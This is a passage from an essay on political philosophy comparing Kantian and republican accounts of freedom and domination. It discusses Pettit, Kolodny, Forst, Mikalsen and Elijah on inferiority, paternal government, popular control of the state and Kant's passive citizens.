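| Strong neighbour, no effective law | She does not wrong Tom, but both lack assurance (inferred) | She dominates Tom (inferred from what Pettit says about a state of nature) |
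| Mugger in a society of equals | Wrongs the victim by acting (stated for assault by Love) | Dominates the victim (stated by Pettit); does not (stated by Gädeke) |
| Harmless nap | Wrongs the owner (stated by Ripstein) | Slight interference; the power to enter matters more (inferred) |
| Rival shop, sellers roughly equal | No wrong (stated by Ripstein) | No domination (stated by Pettit) |
| Rival chain that spares the shop | No wrong (inferred) | Domination (inferred) |
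| Rich neighbour's gifts | No wrong by the neighbour (inferred) | Unclear; depends on the starting point (inferred) |
| Mary for five labourers | Forbidden (inferred from Love's general claim) | Depends on the results, unless republicans add a right (inferred) |

### Kolodny's complaint about inferiority

Ada's situation is objectionable partly because she has to flatter a neighbour who never has to flatter her. Kolodny thinks republicans and Kantians were trying to express complaints of this kind. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that everyone has a claim against standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. On this view, the slave's real complaint is about being the master's inferior.

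As Pettit summarises the theory, one person can be another's inferior in several ways. The superior may have power over the inferior, have more power over third parties than the inferior does, or receive more regard without deserving it. *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny, 2025) gives separate examples of the last two. In the first, drivers in a prejudiced society give lifts to white hitchhikers but never to Black ones. No driver interferes with the Black hitchhikers, but the white hitchhikers have an advantage over them. In the second, the law punishes assaults on white people more harshly than assaults on Black people, although both punishments deter equally well. Neither group has more power as a result, but the law gives them different statuses.

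Kolodny does not object to every inequality of this sort. Icardi lists several of his "tempering factors", which make a hierarchy less objectionable or unobjectionable. An encounter may be brief, like a passenger's with a flight attendant. A superior, such as a teacher, may be able to command only certain things, or the inferior may be able to leave easily. Kolodny also thinks that only a human being can be another's superior, so a company may have power over its workers but cannot be their superior.

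Kolodny objects that domination, as republicans understand it, is an "unstable amalgam" of a concern with protection from invasion and a concern with hierarchy. A mugger can invade someone he does not outrank, and a kind master is still the slave's superior even if he never invades. Kramer's gentle giant, who could rule his neighbours but lives alone in the hills, invades no one, and Icardi reports that Kolodny does not consider him anyone's superior. Kolodny thinks Gädeke's work supports his diagnosis. She denies that opportunistic power is domination because it expresses no difference in status, and he thinks this makes hers a theory of inferiority, even though she calls it domination.

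Icardi answers that Gädeke's idea of systemic domination, unlike Kolodny's theory, explains how an unemployed woman can be in a disempowered position before she has any particular employer, when there is no individual whose inferior she is. Kolodny replies that his theory covers such cases, because people in the favoured group have more power than she does even if none of them has power over her. He also finds it strange to speak of domination where nobody dominates.

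On the same diagnosis, Ripstein's examples would raise different complaints, since the nap involves only invasion and the kind master's position involves only hierarchy. Ripstein explains both by saying that one person gets to decide what another's means are for. Kolodny's distinction suggests that this explanation is incomplete for the slave, who must also live as someone's inferior. It does not show that the explanation is wrong, since the two complaints may have a common source.

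For his own theory, Kolodny needs a reason why inferiority is bad in itself. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, asks whether Kolodny has given an adequate one. Pettit quotes Kolodny's suggestion that our dislike of inferiority is a legacy of the pecking orders of other social animals. That may explain where the dislike comes from, but it does not show that it is justified.

### Pettit's reply to Kolodny

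In his September 2026 reply, Pettit accepts that slavery and caste inspired both theories. He concludes that the theories describe different ideals, because slavery and caste are wrong for many reasons. He rejects Kolodny's claim that words such as "mastery" and "servitude" refer to rank. In his view, a master is someone with power over another person, and higher rank usually follows from that power.

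Kolodny also objects that the republican account makes domination inescapable, because other people could always band together against any one person. Pettit answers, as he did about the train passengers, that a group that has not formed has no power over anyone.

Pettit's main counter-argument concerns attitudes. As he reads Kolodny, greater power makes one person another's superior only if the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or the weaker party submits to it out of fear or gratitude. Pettit applies this to Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If subordination is the problem, it disappears if Torvald is thoroughly well disposed towards Nora and perhaps regrets having the power. Nora could also end her subordination by becoming indifferent or defiant, and Pettit adds that she would have herself to blame if she didn't. A law that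 removed Torvald's power would end his domination of Nora whatever either of them felt.

This is a serious problem for a theory meant to explain what is wrong with having a kind master. But Kolodny has more to say about Nora than Pettit allows. Under a law that puts wives under their husbands, women receive less regard than men and have less power in their dealings with other people. Torvald cannot change that by being kind, just as a kind white man could not change the unequal punishments in Kolodny's example. Pettit says we may assume that his argument also holds for differences in comparative power and status, but that is doubtful because one couple's attitudes do not alter how a whole society ranks husband and wife.

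Pettit's argument works better where there is no wider society. Suppose two people are alone on an island, and one could easily overpower the other. The stronger never does so, claims no authority and wishes they were equally strong, and the weaker is not afraid. On Kolodny's theory, as Pettit reads it, nobody is subordinate. A Kantian who looks only at authority will also find nothing wrong. Pettit would still say the weaker islander is dominated.

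## How each account reconciles freedom with the power of the state

Kantians and republicans both want a state that protects people from one another. But the police who could keep the retired wrestler out of Tom's house could also break down Tom's door, and neither Tom nor the wrestler could resist them. A state can tax, imprison and conscript people who have nowhere else to go. If a master's unused power makes a slave unfree, then everyone who lives under a state seems to be unfree too, even if it governs well. Pettit describes this as the problem of guarding against the guardian. Kant tries to solve it by asking in whose name the state makes law, and Pettit by asking who can check the state.

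### Law made in everyone's name

Kant held that even good people are insecure until they live under public law, so he did not think they could avoid the problem by doing without a state. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that this insecurity entitles anyone to require their neighbours to join a civil order or move away.

Once they join, somebody has to make the laws. Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), explained why no individual may do this for everyone else. His argument runs roughly as follows:

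1. A public law settles for everyone what they may and may not do.
2. People cannot wrong themselves by what they decide for themselves, but they can wrong others by deciding for them.
3. If one person made the law, the others would need a further law to limit what that person could decide for them.
4. So the only law that cannot wrong anyone is one that all the people make for all the people.

Kant called the source of such law the united will, and the basic law that comes from it the original contract. The contract is an idea that obliges legislators to make only laws that a whole people could have agreed to. Kant did not believe that any people had ever signed one. His example is a war tax. If everyone pays in proportion, people who think the war unnecessary cannot call the tax unjust, because the war may be unavoidable. But if some landowners had to pay while others of the same class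 were exempt, the tax would be unjust, because a whole people could never agree to that.

A tax inspector who collects money under a law of the right kind does not become anyone's master, because she is not deciding for her own purposes how other people's money will be used. If she demands a bribe, she uses her office for a private purpose and subjects the taxpayer to her choice. The state is equally strong in both cases, but only in the second does someone use that strength for a private purpose. This distinction fits Kant's general concern with authority over people rather than the ability to interfere with them.

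One objection is that people who could have agreed to a law may never have agreed to it. Kolodny doubts that citizens can ever turn the state's commands into commands they give themselves, and Pettit thinks it absurd to suppose that each citizen identifies with the state. Kant's theory does not require citizens to identify with the state. He accepted that a whole people will never be unanimous about particular laws, and thought it enough if everyone could accept the principle of deciding by majority, usually through representatives. But his test is easy to pass, because legislators may treat a law as just if a people could possibly agree to it, even if the actual people would probably refuse.

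Kant also applied his argument inconsistently. He thought the laws should protect all women, and men who sold only their services, such as barbers, but he gave neither group a right to help make those laws. If nobody can decide for another person without injustice, then those he excluded had the same complaint against the voters as a people has against a single lawgiver. Modern Kantians can remove the inconsistency by giving every adult a vote.

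### Paternal government

In the same part of *Theory and Practice*, in his best-known remarks about a benevolent ruler, Kant imagined a government that treats its people as a father treats his young children. The subjects wait for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and only his kindness makes him want them to be happy at all. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism", a stronger phrase than he used there for any cruel government.

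Kant objects to paternal government partly because people disagree so much about happiness, and change their minds about it so often, that no general law could be based on it. His more basic objection, which applies even to rulers who judge correctly what will make their subjects happy, is that the subjects of a paternal government have no rights. Suppose one widow receives a pension because the king is fond of widows, and another receives the same amount under a law that entitles her to it. If the money fails to arrive, the second widow can demand it, but the first can only appeal to the king's goodwill.

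Making the ruler much wiser than the subjects would not help either. In a note in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant imagined the highest being he could think of apart from God, a "great Aeon". If he and the Aeon both did their duty in their own positions, he saw no reason why he should have only a duty to obey and the Aeon a right to command. He made an exception for God, but only because the concept of duty does not apply to him. The Aeon's superior wisdom might be a good reason to take its advice, but on this view it gives the Aeon no authority.

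Kant returned to the kind ruler in *The Contest of Faculties* (1798), where he asked why no ruler had ever dared to announce that the people had no rights against him and owed their happiness entirely to his beneficence. He answered that the announcement would rouse all the subjects against the ruler, even if he had kept them as well fed and protected as a flock of sheep. He wrote that beings with freedom care about both their comforts and the principle on which others provide them. This prediction is doubtful, because many people have lived contentedly under rulers who said nearly as much. But the example shows that the complaint is about the terms on which the subjects live, because the announcement would reveal those terms without changing how the ruler treated anyone.

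Kant objects to paternal government, but not to every law that does people good. Suppose one queen orders her subjects to be in bed by ten because they will be healthier, and another forbids drumming after ten because people are entitled to quiet in their own homes. Both towns may be equally silent at night, and their people may sleep equally well. But the first queen has decided how her subjects should live, whereas the second has limited only what hers may do to one another, so they can still stay up all night.

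### The monarch who rules in a republican spirit

The second queen is unelected, but Kant allowed that a monarch could govern in a republican way. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he distinguished who holds supreme power in a state from how they use it. Whether one person, a few, or everyone holds it, the government is republican if the executive is separate from the legislature, and despotic if the ruler carries out laws of his own making and so treats the public will as his private will. Kant noted that Frederick II of Prussia had "at least said" he was only the highest servant of the state.

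By this standard, Kant thought that democracy was necessarily despotic. He used "democracy" to mean a state in which the assembled citizens both make decisions and carry them out. Ancient Athens is a good example, although he did not mention it here. Athenians could vote to exile a man for ten years without charging him with anything. Kant would say that in such a vote "all" decide against one who does not agree, so they are not really all.

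In *The Contest of Faculties*, Kant went further and said that monarchs have a duty to govern in a republican way. They should give their people the laws that a people with mature reason would give itself, even though they don't ask for its consent. Yet Kant considered the fatherly ruler, who also governs without asking for consent, the worst despot conceivable.

The two passages are consistent because Kant had more than one idea of despotism. *Despotism*, an entry in a lexicon of Kant's terms, distinguishes two kinds, failing to divide the state's powers and governing for the sake of the citizens' happiness. Either can occur without the other. A parliament with a separate executive could impose a bedtime on everyone for their own good, and a king who held all power could care only about his subjects' rights. Kant's republican monarch has to avoid both faults. He treats his subjects as adults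 who could have made the laws themselves, not as children, as the fatherly ruler does.

Even so, Kant regarded such a monarch as a stage on the way to a proper republic, partly because of the risk of a bad successor. He quoted Alexander Pope's line that whatever government is best administered is best, and replied that good rulers are no proof of a good constitution. He thought nobody had ruled better than the Roman emperors Titus and Marcus Aurelius, yet they left their thrones to Domitian and Commodus, who became notorious for cruelty. People knew early on that both heirs were unfit, and the emperors had the power to exclude them. Kant concluded that a good constitution would have prevented the successions. Demiray (2021), in *The Incongruity Between Kant's Republicanism and His Conception of Sovereignty*, adds that Kant later called rule by one person the most dangerous form for a people,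 because it leads so easily to despotism.

Paley could have accepted this argument, since it is about what people have reason to expect. It would not apply to an emperor certain to live for ever and never change, but Kant's claim that one individual's will cannot legislate for a commonwealth still would. When a monarch asks what laws his people could agree to, he stands in for them, and he alone judges whether he has answered correctly. Kant wrote that in a true republic, by contrast, "law itself rules and depends upon no particular person". He called such a republic the final end of public right and held that existing governments have a duty to approach it through reform.

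Taylor (2006), in *Democratic Transitions and the Progress of Absolutism in Kant's Political Thought*, argues that Kant sincerely supported enlightened monarchs throughout his career, but considered their rule enlightened only if it would eventually end itself. On this reading, the monarch keeps order with a strong army while allowing people to argue freely in print. At first, he can permit more debate than a half-enlightened republic, which might be tempted to censor ideas that offended its voters. As people learn to think for themselves, he gradually hands decisions about war and taxation to their representatives.

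The monarch can do this without being kind. On Taylor's reading, Kant expects him to need educated subjects and their money to compete with other states, so each reform serves his immediate interest even though the reforms together take away his power. The transition therefore depends less on goodwill, but it is also less certain, because a monarch has reason to stop if he can see where the reforms are leading, and may not need them at all if he has no serious rivals.

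Other scholars are less generous to Kant. Taylor reports that Frederick Beiser accuses him of compromising with the status quo, and *Reading Conflict of the Faculties Politically* (2022) defends him against John Zammito's charge that he went out of his way to accommodate enlightened autocracy. Kant's position also raises a philosophical worry. A monarch who keeps power because he thinks his people are not yet ready for self-government is judging their maturity, much as a father does. Unlike the fatherly despot, he lets them decide how to live in the meantime and is supposed to be preparing them to do without him. But if he keeps finding that they are not ready, the two rulers become hard to tell apart.

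### Popular control

By Pettit's definition, even the best republican-minded monarch dominates his subjects, because he can stop ruling in that spirit whenever he likes. He dominates them even though they could have agreed to every law he has made. They would be free only if they shared control of the state.

In his 2026 paper, Pettit describes three powers that would make a state a master. One is corralling power, the ability to confine people within the state's borders. Everyone must live under some state or other, but Pettit attributes this to history rather than to any state's will, so he does not think it alone gives a state corralling power. Citizens can uphold a constitution that guarantees their right to leave. Every other country might still refuse them entry, and Pettit concedes that their own state may be able to do little about that.

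The remedy for discriminatory power, such as a village council's power to give Mary away, is the rule of law. Laws must be general, reasonably stable and understandable, and different agencies must interpret them in the same way. Pettit doubts that officials would respect these limits if one body held all the power, so he wants separate authorities that check one another, including independent courts. Republicans traditionally called this arrangement a mixed constitution.

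A state could respect all these limits and still have discretionary power to impose whatever uniform laws it liked. It might, for example, ban everyone from keeping dogs without discriminating against anybody. Pettit's remedy is popular control. Citizens choose their legislators and, directly or through the legislature, oversee other appointments. They can also contest what the state does in the courts, in the media or in the streets. One person who challenges a decision can act in the people's name, as long as others accept that the constitution entitles anyone to do so. His account therefore does not require most citizens to be active on any particular issue.

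### The prison next door

No citizen controls the state alone, and in any large society many people will dislike any given decision. Pettit must therefore explain how a power that belongs to everyone together can protect each person separately. He proposes what he calls the tough-luck test, which requires that people who lose have good reason to think the decision was just bad luck for them, and not necessarily the result of the authorities' ill will or indifference.

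His example is a decision to build a prison near someone's home. Suppose the government announces that it will choose among five sites for a new prison according to cost, road access and the number of people living nearby. Rosa lives beside one of them. She speaks at a public hearing and appeals to a tribunal, but the tribunal finds that the officials applied the criteria correctly, and the government builds the prison behind her garden. She can be furious and still see that the same procedure could just as easily have put the prison near someone else's home.

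Now suppose the minister chose the site because Rosa's town had voted for the opposition. The decision fails the test if the criteria would have favoured another site, but passes if they would have favoured Rosa's site anyway, even though the minister was glad to punish the town. Pettit says that some hostility does not matter as long as the proper operation of the system would have produced the same result without it. What Rosa believes about the minister's motives makes no difference either, because she may be wrong. Even if the decision passes, she can go on campaigning to have the prison moved.

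The test is harder to apply when the same people keep losing. Land is cheap in Rosa's town because its residents are poor, so a rule that favours cheap sites may bring them a landfill and a motorway after the prison. The officials may not dislike them, and each decision may follow the published rules. But after the third project, it would be odd to tell the residents that they had been unlucky. Pettit can avoid saying so in two ways. He counts indifference as well as hostility, and a government that never asks where such projects end up under its rules is surely indifferent. He also requires citizens to share equally in controlling the state, and he criticises Kolodny for defining equal influence so weakly that a permanent minority could have it. But to use either reply, Pettit has to judge how much attention and influence the town is owed, and people with different values will disagree about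 that.

A monarch can apply Kant's test alone, but not Pettit's. He can honestly ask himself whether a whole people could agree to a rule for siting prisons. Suppose he adopts the government's criteria, applies them fairly and picks the field behind Rosa's house. By Kant's standards, she has no complaint about the rule, although the constitution still needs reform. By Pettit's standards, she does have a complaint, because the site was up to the monarch. He chose it for good reasons, but he could have put the prison anywhere.

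### Whether Kant wanted an undivided sovereign

Pettit thinks that Kant shared the older republicans' idea of freedom but abandoned the institutions that protected it. In *Two Republican Traditions*, he argued that Rousseau and Kant had accepted a doctrine of Thomas Hobbes and the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin, who held that every state must have a single, undivided sovereign because any attempt to share supreme power would end in conflict. Pettit argued that this doctrine left no place for a mixed constitution or for citizens to contest what the state does, and he connected the doctrine with Kant's denial that subjects may resist even an unjust ruler. In his 2026 paper, he again listed Kant, with Hobbes and Rousseau, among those who raised a problem about having a separate body control the sovereign.

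Kant's separation of powers seems to refute Pettit's charge, and it would refute it if the charge were that Kant wanted one person to hold all the power. Kant defined republican government by this separation, and in the *Doctrine of Right* he assigned lawmaking, governing and judging to different persons. The legislature can dismiss the head of the executive but cannot punish him. Kant called a ruler who both makes the laws and carries them out a despot, and this is the kind of ruler Hobbes preferred.

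Kant separated the powers of the state, but not so that they could restrain one another. He compared them to the steps of a syllogism, in which the legislature supplies a general rule and the executive applies it to particular cases. This explains why different people should do the two jobs, but it gives nobody a veto over the legislature, so no court can strike down an unjust law. Pettit's mixed constitution, by contrast, depends on bodies that can obstruct each other.

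Kant also argued against checking the head of state, and his argument closely resembles one in Hobbes's *Leviathan*. In *Theory and Practice*, Kant wrote that the head of state must be the one person whom nobody may coerce. If someone could coerce him, that person would be above him, and he would not be the head. We would then have to ask who could coerce that person, and so on without end. The resemblance is good evidence for Pettit's claim about Kant's debt to the theorists of undivided sovereignty.

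The argument works only if the powers in a state form a ladder, with each level controlling the one below. They could form a circle. A court can annul a statute, a parliament can set the court's budget and approve its judges, voters can dismiss the parliament, and the court can convict any voter of a crime. Every person and body is then subject to control without an endless series of controllers. A Kantian might reply that if court and parliament each claim the last word on the same question, citizens won't know which law binds them, and people need a state largely because they need a common judge. This can happen, but constitutions reduce the danger by giving different bodies the last word on different questions, and the danger does not show that one body must have the last word on everything.

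Kant left citizens some room to contest what the state does. Those who bear an unequal share of a war levy may object to it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he wanted a lively public sphere where people could criticise the state. But these citizens can only try to persuade the sovereign. In Pettit's republic, Rosa can take the government to a tribunal, and if she wins, the government has to build the prison somewhere else.

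A modern Kantian does not have to defend Kant on this point. Demiray argues that Kant's belief in a sovereign who is a definite person or group conflicts with his own republicanism, because the law in a true republic is not supposed to depend on any particular person. He suggests that all of Kant's forms of sovereignty, including monarchy, should be treated as despotism, and that a republic has no such sovereign. This would bring Kant's institutions much closer to Pettit's without changing Kant's idea of freedom. Pettit's criticism is therefore largely right about Kant's constitution, but it gives no reason to reject independence as an account of freedom.

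### Whether the people would be another master

Pettit's solution faces a version of the problem that Kant raised about the head of state. Thomas Simpson put it forward in 2017 as a challenge to the republican ideal itself, and Kolodny has taken it up. In outline, the argument is:

1. The state dominates its citizens unless some body can check it.
2. A body that can check the state has enough power to interfere with any individual citizen.
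3. If the people as a whole are that body, nothing else checks them.
4. So the people as a whole dominate each citizen.

Making the people the final check would then only replace one master with another. Rosa might be safe from the minister, but everyone else in the country could do what they liked to her if they acted together.

Pettit rejects the second step by distinguishing plan-making bodies from plan-taking teams. A local council responsible for public safety is a plan-making body, because it can consider any danger that arises, form a view about it and decide what to do. The lifeguards it hires for the beach are a plan-taking team. They have a few plans, such as what to do when a current carries a swimmer out to sea, and each lifeguard acts on the right plan expecting the others to do the same. Pettit thinks the people who control a democratic state are also a plan-taking team. The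 constitution gives them plans for electing legislators, challenging laws and holding officials to account, but no plan for attacking Rosa. Similarly, a city's drivers control traffic together by following the rules of the road, but this does not enable them to act together against cyclists.

Kolodny replies that the people could stop checking the state and let it do the persecuting, without attacking anyone themselves. Pettit answers that people who can do something together cannot necessarily stop doing it together. He compares Kolodny's argument to that of Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French writer, who thought that subjects could bring down a despot by ceasing to obey, because he depends on their obedience. But each subject obeys expecting the rest to obey, and without a shared plan for disobedience, none of them can count on the others to join in.

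This is a good reply to the claim that any group with a lot of collective power must dominate its members, but it does not show that a plan-taking team is harmless. Pettit himself says that the lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Whether a team is harmless depends on what its plans allow. The Athenian vote on exile was a ready plan, with fixed rules that everyone understood, and its purpose was to let the people remove one man. Modern constitutions also contain plans that fix the procedure but leave open what people can use it to decide. In 2009, Swiss voters banned the building of minarets through a procedure that allows citizens to propose constitutional amendments. They restricted what a religious minority could build without becoming a plan-making body. An election can serve the same purpose if a party promises to persecute someone.

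Pettit would not defend a constitution that allowed this. A Swiss Muslim had good reason to see the ban as a sign of hostility, so it fails the tough-luck test. His best answer is that the people's plans must be subject to limits that courts and other authorities can enforce even against a majority. But then Rosa's protection depends on the mixed constitution as well as on the people acting as a team. Pettit also accepts that a people might one day use its democratic habits to change the constitution by illegal means, as he thinks Americans did when they adopted theirs in 1787. But he does not count a power that the people might acquire as a power they have over Rosa now.

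*Domination and enforcement* accepts that this kind of reply, which Pettit first developed with the philosopher Frank Lovett in 2019, may save the ideal of non-domination from incoherence. But the paper argues that the reply doesn't show that freedom requires a state, because Rosa's protection, like Tom's, still depends on other people's willingness to provide it.

Kantians who care only about authority have a shorter answer to Simpson. They can accept that any large group of people is strong enough to ruin one of its members, because on their view the member is unfree only if the law entitles the group to do it, as the law of Athens did.

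## Theories that combine Kant with republicanism

Kantians can give Simpson that short answer only if they hold that people strong enough to ruin Rosa do not reduce her freedom as long as the law forbids them to use that strength. Some philosophers think this view neglects the problem of power. But they also want rights that nobody may override for a better overall result, which Pettit's account doesn't supply, so they combine Kant's account of right or justification with the republican concern about domination. Such theories are usually called "Kantian republicanism," but as Elijah points out in *Kantian-Republicanism* (2025), Kolodny uses the term for Kantians and republicans together, while Frank Lovett uses it for a possible theory in which no good result can override the duty not to dominate others.

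### Forst's right to justification

Rainer Forst, a political philosopher in Frankfurt, begins with justice rather than freedom. In *A Kantian Republican Conception of Justice as Nondomination* (2013), he asks why Pettit's general theory of legitimate government does not include a notion of justice. He bases his own notion of justice on a principle of justification, under which nobody should be subject to norms or arrangements that others cannot properly justify to them as a free and equal person.

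Forst defines domination as subjection to actions, norms or institutions "without adequate justification", in a passage that Pettit quotes. Adequate reasons must be reciprocal and general. People who offer a reciprocal reason claim nothing they would deny to others and don't assume that others share their values or needs. A general reason is one that everyone affected could share, given their own legitimate interests. Suppose a town council closes the swimming pool on Sundays. If the council does this because Sunday is holy, it is asking swimmers of other faiths to live by the councillors' religion. The lifeguards' need for a day off, with Sunday being the quietest day, might be an adequate reason.

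Forst thinks that good reasons are not enough, and that each person must also be able to demand them and help decide whether they are adequate. A kind master who considers every instruction from the slave's point of view, and even explains himself each evening, still dominates the slave, because the slave cannot make him answer and no reason could justify slavery to the slave as an equal. Kant's republican-minded monarch can decide alone which laws a whole people could agree to, but on Forst's view he would have to put the question to the people. This brings Forst closer to Pettit, who thinks Rosa has a complaint even against a monarch who chose the prison site fairly.

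Forst puts justice before freedom of choice because he thinks only justice can show which freedoms people owe one another. A landlord wants to be free to evict people at a month's notice, and a tenant wants to be free to stay, so an appeal to free choice doesn't favour either of them. Valentini made a related argument against Ripstein, that we must know people's rights before we can tell who is free. Forst accepts that rights come first, but he begins with only one, the right to justification, and the others depend on what people can justify to one another.

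Forst also holds that justice is mainly about people's standing and secondarily about who gets which goods. Fundamental justice requires a democratic structure in which people can demand and contest justifications. Maximal justice is the fully justified society they would build through that structure. People need not all agree on a law, provided that nobody could reasonably reject it. The worst off have a qualified veto over economic arrangements that violate their basic standing as equals. For example, if a parliament abolished legal aid to fund a tax cut, tenants who could no longer afford to challenge an eviction might use this veto even if most voters liked the cut.

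Forst takes from Kant the idea that people must be authors of the laws they live under, along with a right that doesn't give way to other goods, and from the republicans the idea that domination is the central political wrong. His view settles the dispute about Mary in the Kantians' favour, since nobody could justify to her that she should serve the landowner for life so that five others can go free. Unlike Ripstein, Forst also gives people's interests a role, because people can appeal to them when they accept or reject a reason.

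### Pettit's reply to Forst

Pettit examines three of Forst's claims and concludes that the two theories are remarkably close. He accepts that persons are equals with a right to justification, apart from the dispute over whether respect is a right or a very demanding good. He says the republican ideal of a free person presupposes beings who deserve such respect, and he admits that *Republicanism* may have given choice too large a role.

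Forst also claims that people must actively share in the power to demand justification. He objects that under Pettit's theory, citizens could be free merely by living under institutions that protect them. A chapter title in Forst's *The Noumenal Republic* (2024) calls the rival theory "the Neo-Republican Machine", which fits this objection. Pettit answers with the eyeball test, which he thinks naturally suggests that only the people the institutions protect can say whether they have good reason to fear someone richer or better connected.

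This answer is hard to reconcile with Pettit's other remarks about the test. A timid person with full protection passes it, so people's own judgement of whether they have reason to fear can't be decisive. Pettit could say that people's testimony is the best evidence about their position. But then a well-informed official could in principle apply the test without asking them, which is what Forst objects to.

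Pettit thinks his disagreement with Forst over the word "arbitrary" is only verbal. Forst calls a power arbitrary if its holder cannot justify it to the people subject to it, while Pettit calls it arbitrary if it leaves the holder's will in charge. Pettit says they both think such a power is unjustifiable because it puts someone else in charge, so their positions may be "notational variants" of one theory.

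That would be true only if the uncontrolled powers were exactly the unjustifiable ones. One possible counterexample is the gambler whose sister manages his wages under a court order. By Pettit's 2012 wording, she dominates him. Forst would ask whether the man could reasonably reject the arrangement. If he has lost his rent money every month for ten years and his children have gone hungry, perhaps he could not reasonably reject it, and then Forst's definition gives no ground for calling her power domination. Forst could avoid this result by insisting that an adequate arrangement must let the man contest it himself.

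Forst also claims that justice fundamentally requires democratic institutions through which people can seek justification. Pettit reaches the same conclusion by first working out how the law should protect people from one another and then asking who may control the law. A benevolent elite could protect people well against their neighbours, but those people would depend on the elite's continuing goodwill, so they would have what Pettit calls private freedom without public freedom.

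Pettit ends by raising a possible disagreement with Forst. He strongly favours the view that democracies choose certain protections because those protections would make people free of one another's power. He suspects that Forst is attracted to the view that the protections have this effect because a democracy chose them.

Suppose tenants have every chance to argue and vote, and most of them support a law that allows eviction at a week's notice. On Pettit's view, landlords may still dominate them, and the democracy has made a mistake. The view he attributes to Forst makes that mistake harder to identify, unless the law weakens the tenants' ability to demand justification later. That view is nearer to Kant's, because Kant thought only a public will could settle what people owe one another over property. If Pettit's suspicion about Forst is correct, Forst's theory agrees with Kant that law creates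 people's independence, rather than protecting something we can describe without reference to law.

### Mikalsen on poverty and inequality

In *Redistribution in the Kantian State*, Mikalsen (2025) calls for a "deontic-republican" critique of inequality. "Deontic" means that its basic principle limits what anyone may do, whatever the results. Mikalsen keeps Kant's idea of independence as such a limit and uses it to defend the redistribution that many republicans want.

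Mikalsen compares Kant with Pettit's 1997 definition of domination, which depends on whether something forces the powerful to track people's interests. A doctor who treats patients without asking them may serve interests they recognise, but still draws them into a purpose they have not chosen. This is a good objection to the 1997 definition, but it has less force against Pettit's later one, which counts the doctor as dominating the patients because they do not control what the doctor does. Pettit still differs from Kant in treating freedom as a goal to promote rather than a limit on how people may treat each other.

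Poverty is Mikalsen's main example. A long series of honest purchases can leave a few people with most of the property and others with nothing. The poor can then survive only if someone richer chooses to help, even though nobody has taken anything from them. Like Ripstein, Mikalsen holds that private individuals have no legal duty to give. But the state enforces the property rules, so it must guarantee everyone lawful access to what they need.

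This helps with the case of Ada, whose neighbour pays for her medicine and could stop at any time. On this view, he does not wrong her, but the state does, because it enforces his ownership while leaving her survival to his goodwill. This holds even if he never misses a payment, so a power that nobody has misused can be the basis of a Kantian complaint against the state.

Mikalsen considers two objections to the claim that Kant's principles support this conclusion. Luke Davies argues that poor people, unlike people with no land to stand on, can still use what little they have without asking permission. Bo Fang argues that need is a matter of circumstance, whereas Kant's idea of right is purely formal. Mikalsen answers Fang well by arguing that property is a legal relation between persons, so a state that enforces it is partly responsible for who can lawfully eat. Mikalsen replies to Davies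 that poverty and landlessness need only be alike in that property rules enforced by the state leave some people unable to sustain their independence. Mikalsen thinks Davies seems to accept this, since Davies admits that poor people depend on the wealthy for the continued use of their means. A Kantian could add that a person without money needs some owner's permission to use almost anything outside their own body, including bread and a bed.

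Mikalsen also wants to reduce the wealth of the richest, for a different reason. Kant held that governments must reform themselves towards a republic in which citizens make the laws. Mikalsen cites research on American politics which found that when high earners disagree with people on middle or low incomes, the high earners' preferences have a significant effect on policy and the others' have almost none. If great wealth gives some citizens this much influence, the state has a duty to limit that wealth.

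### Elijah on authority and control

Elijah asks why people have a duty to obey the state. In Elijah's reconstruction of Kant, a law binds people only if they give it to themselves, alone or together with others. A state can satisfy this condition if it acts as its people's agent, because an agent's acts count as those of the person it represents. Kant thought people make the state their agent by authorising it.

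Almost nobody has actually authorised the state, so Elijah reads Kant as relying on authorisation by each person's "noumenal" self, the rational self as distinct from the one we know through experience. Elijah finds this hard to accept. If the noumenal self is a separate being, it isn't clear why its consent should bind anybody else. If it is only a point of view that rational people must take, they may have to think of themselves as having authorised the state when they haven't.

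Elijah therefore replaces consent with popular control, using two of Pettit's examples. In the first, a man asks a friend to hide the key to his drinks cabinet. A friend who later refuses to hand it over is carrying out the man's will and does not dominate him. In the second, a rider may steer a horse, let it choose the way and correct it only if it strays, or have no destination in mind but still be able to take the reins. Pettit calls this last kind reserve control. Elijah thinks a people has reserve control over the state if its members could overthrow it together, and that this is enough to make the state their agent.

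The resulting theory keeps Kant's claim that only self-imposed laws can bind, but drops his ban on popular resistance. It doesn't oblige people to obey every law they could have stopped. Kant thought people have a duty not to let others treat them as mere means, so they cannot bind themselves to a law that treats them that way. Their agent therefore cannot bind them to it either. Elijah thinks they would still bear some special responsibility for an unjust law they had the power to prevent.

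The weak point is the step from control to agency. A woman who can dismiss her gardener at any moment is not under his power, even if he prunes her roses too hard. But if he borrows money from a neighbour, she does not owe it. Her control prevents him from dominating her, but it doesn't make his acts hers. The drinks cabinet example seems different because the man gave his friend an instruction, while a people with only reserve control has given none. Elijah replies that a law can count as the people's own even if they didn't intend to make it, and that counting it as theirs best explains why controlled interference isn't domination. The gardener example suggests a simpler explanation, that control protects people from another's will whether or not it makes them responsible for what the other does.

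Elijah also makes Kant's theory less demanding about private power. Kolodny pointed out that if people are free only when nobody can use their belongings without permission, no real state can make them free, since someone will always be able to break a window. Elijah calls this the guarantee problem and avoids it by basing a state's legitimacy on its ability to make law in everyone's name rather than on equal protection. So citizens' unused power over the state is essential to the theory, while the wrestler's unused power over Tom does not affect the state's legitimacy.

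### Servants and other passive citizens

Kant's view of servants is a hard case for theories that combine his account of freedom with the republican one. He distinguished active citizens, who may take part in making the law, from passive citizens, who have only its protection. He counted apprentices, domestic servants, hired woodcutters and all women as passive. A schoolteacher could be an active citizen, but a private tutor could not. Kant said that passive citizens depended on other individuals for their living or protection, yet he insisted that this dependence was "in no way opposed to their freedom and equality as human beings".

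*Kant on civil self-sufficiency* argues that Kant, to prevent corruption, thought people fit to make law only if they did not depend on a private individual's authority for their survival. This would explain why he counted schoolteachers, but not private tutors, as fit to vote. A father could dismiss a tutor who voted the wrong way, whereas a schoolteacher works for the public. Similarly, a landowner with forty servants might in effect cast 41 votes if the servants could vote.

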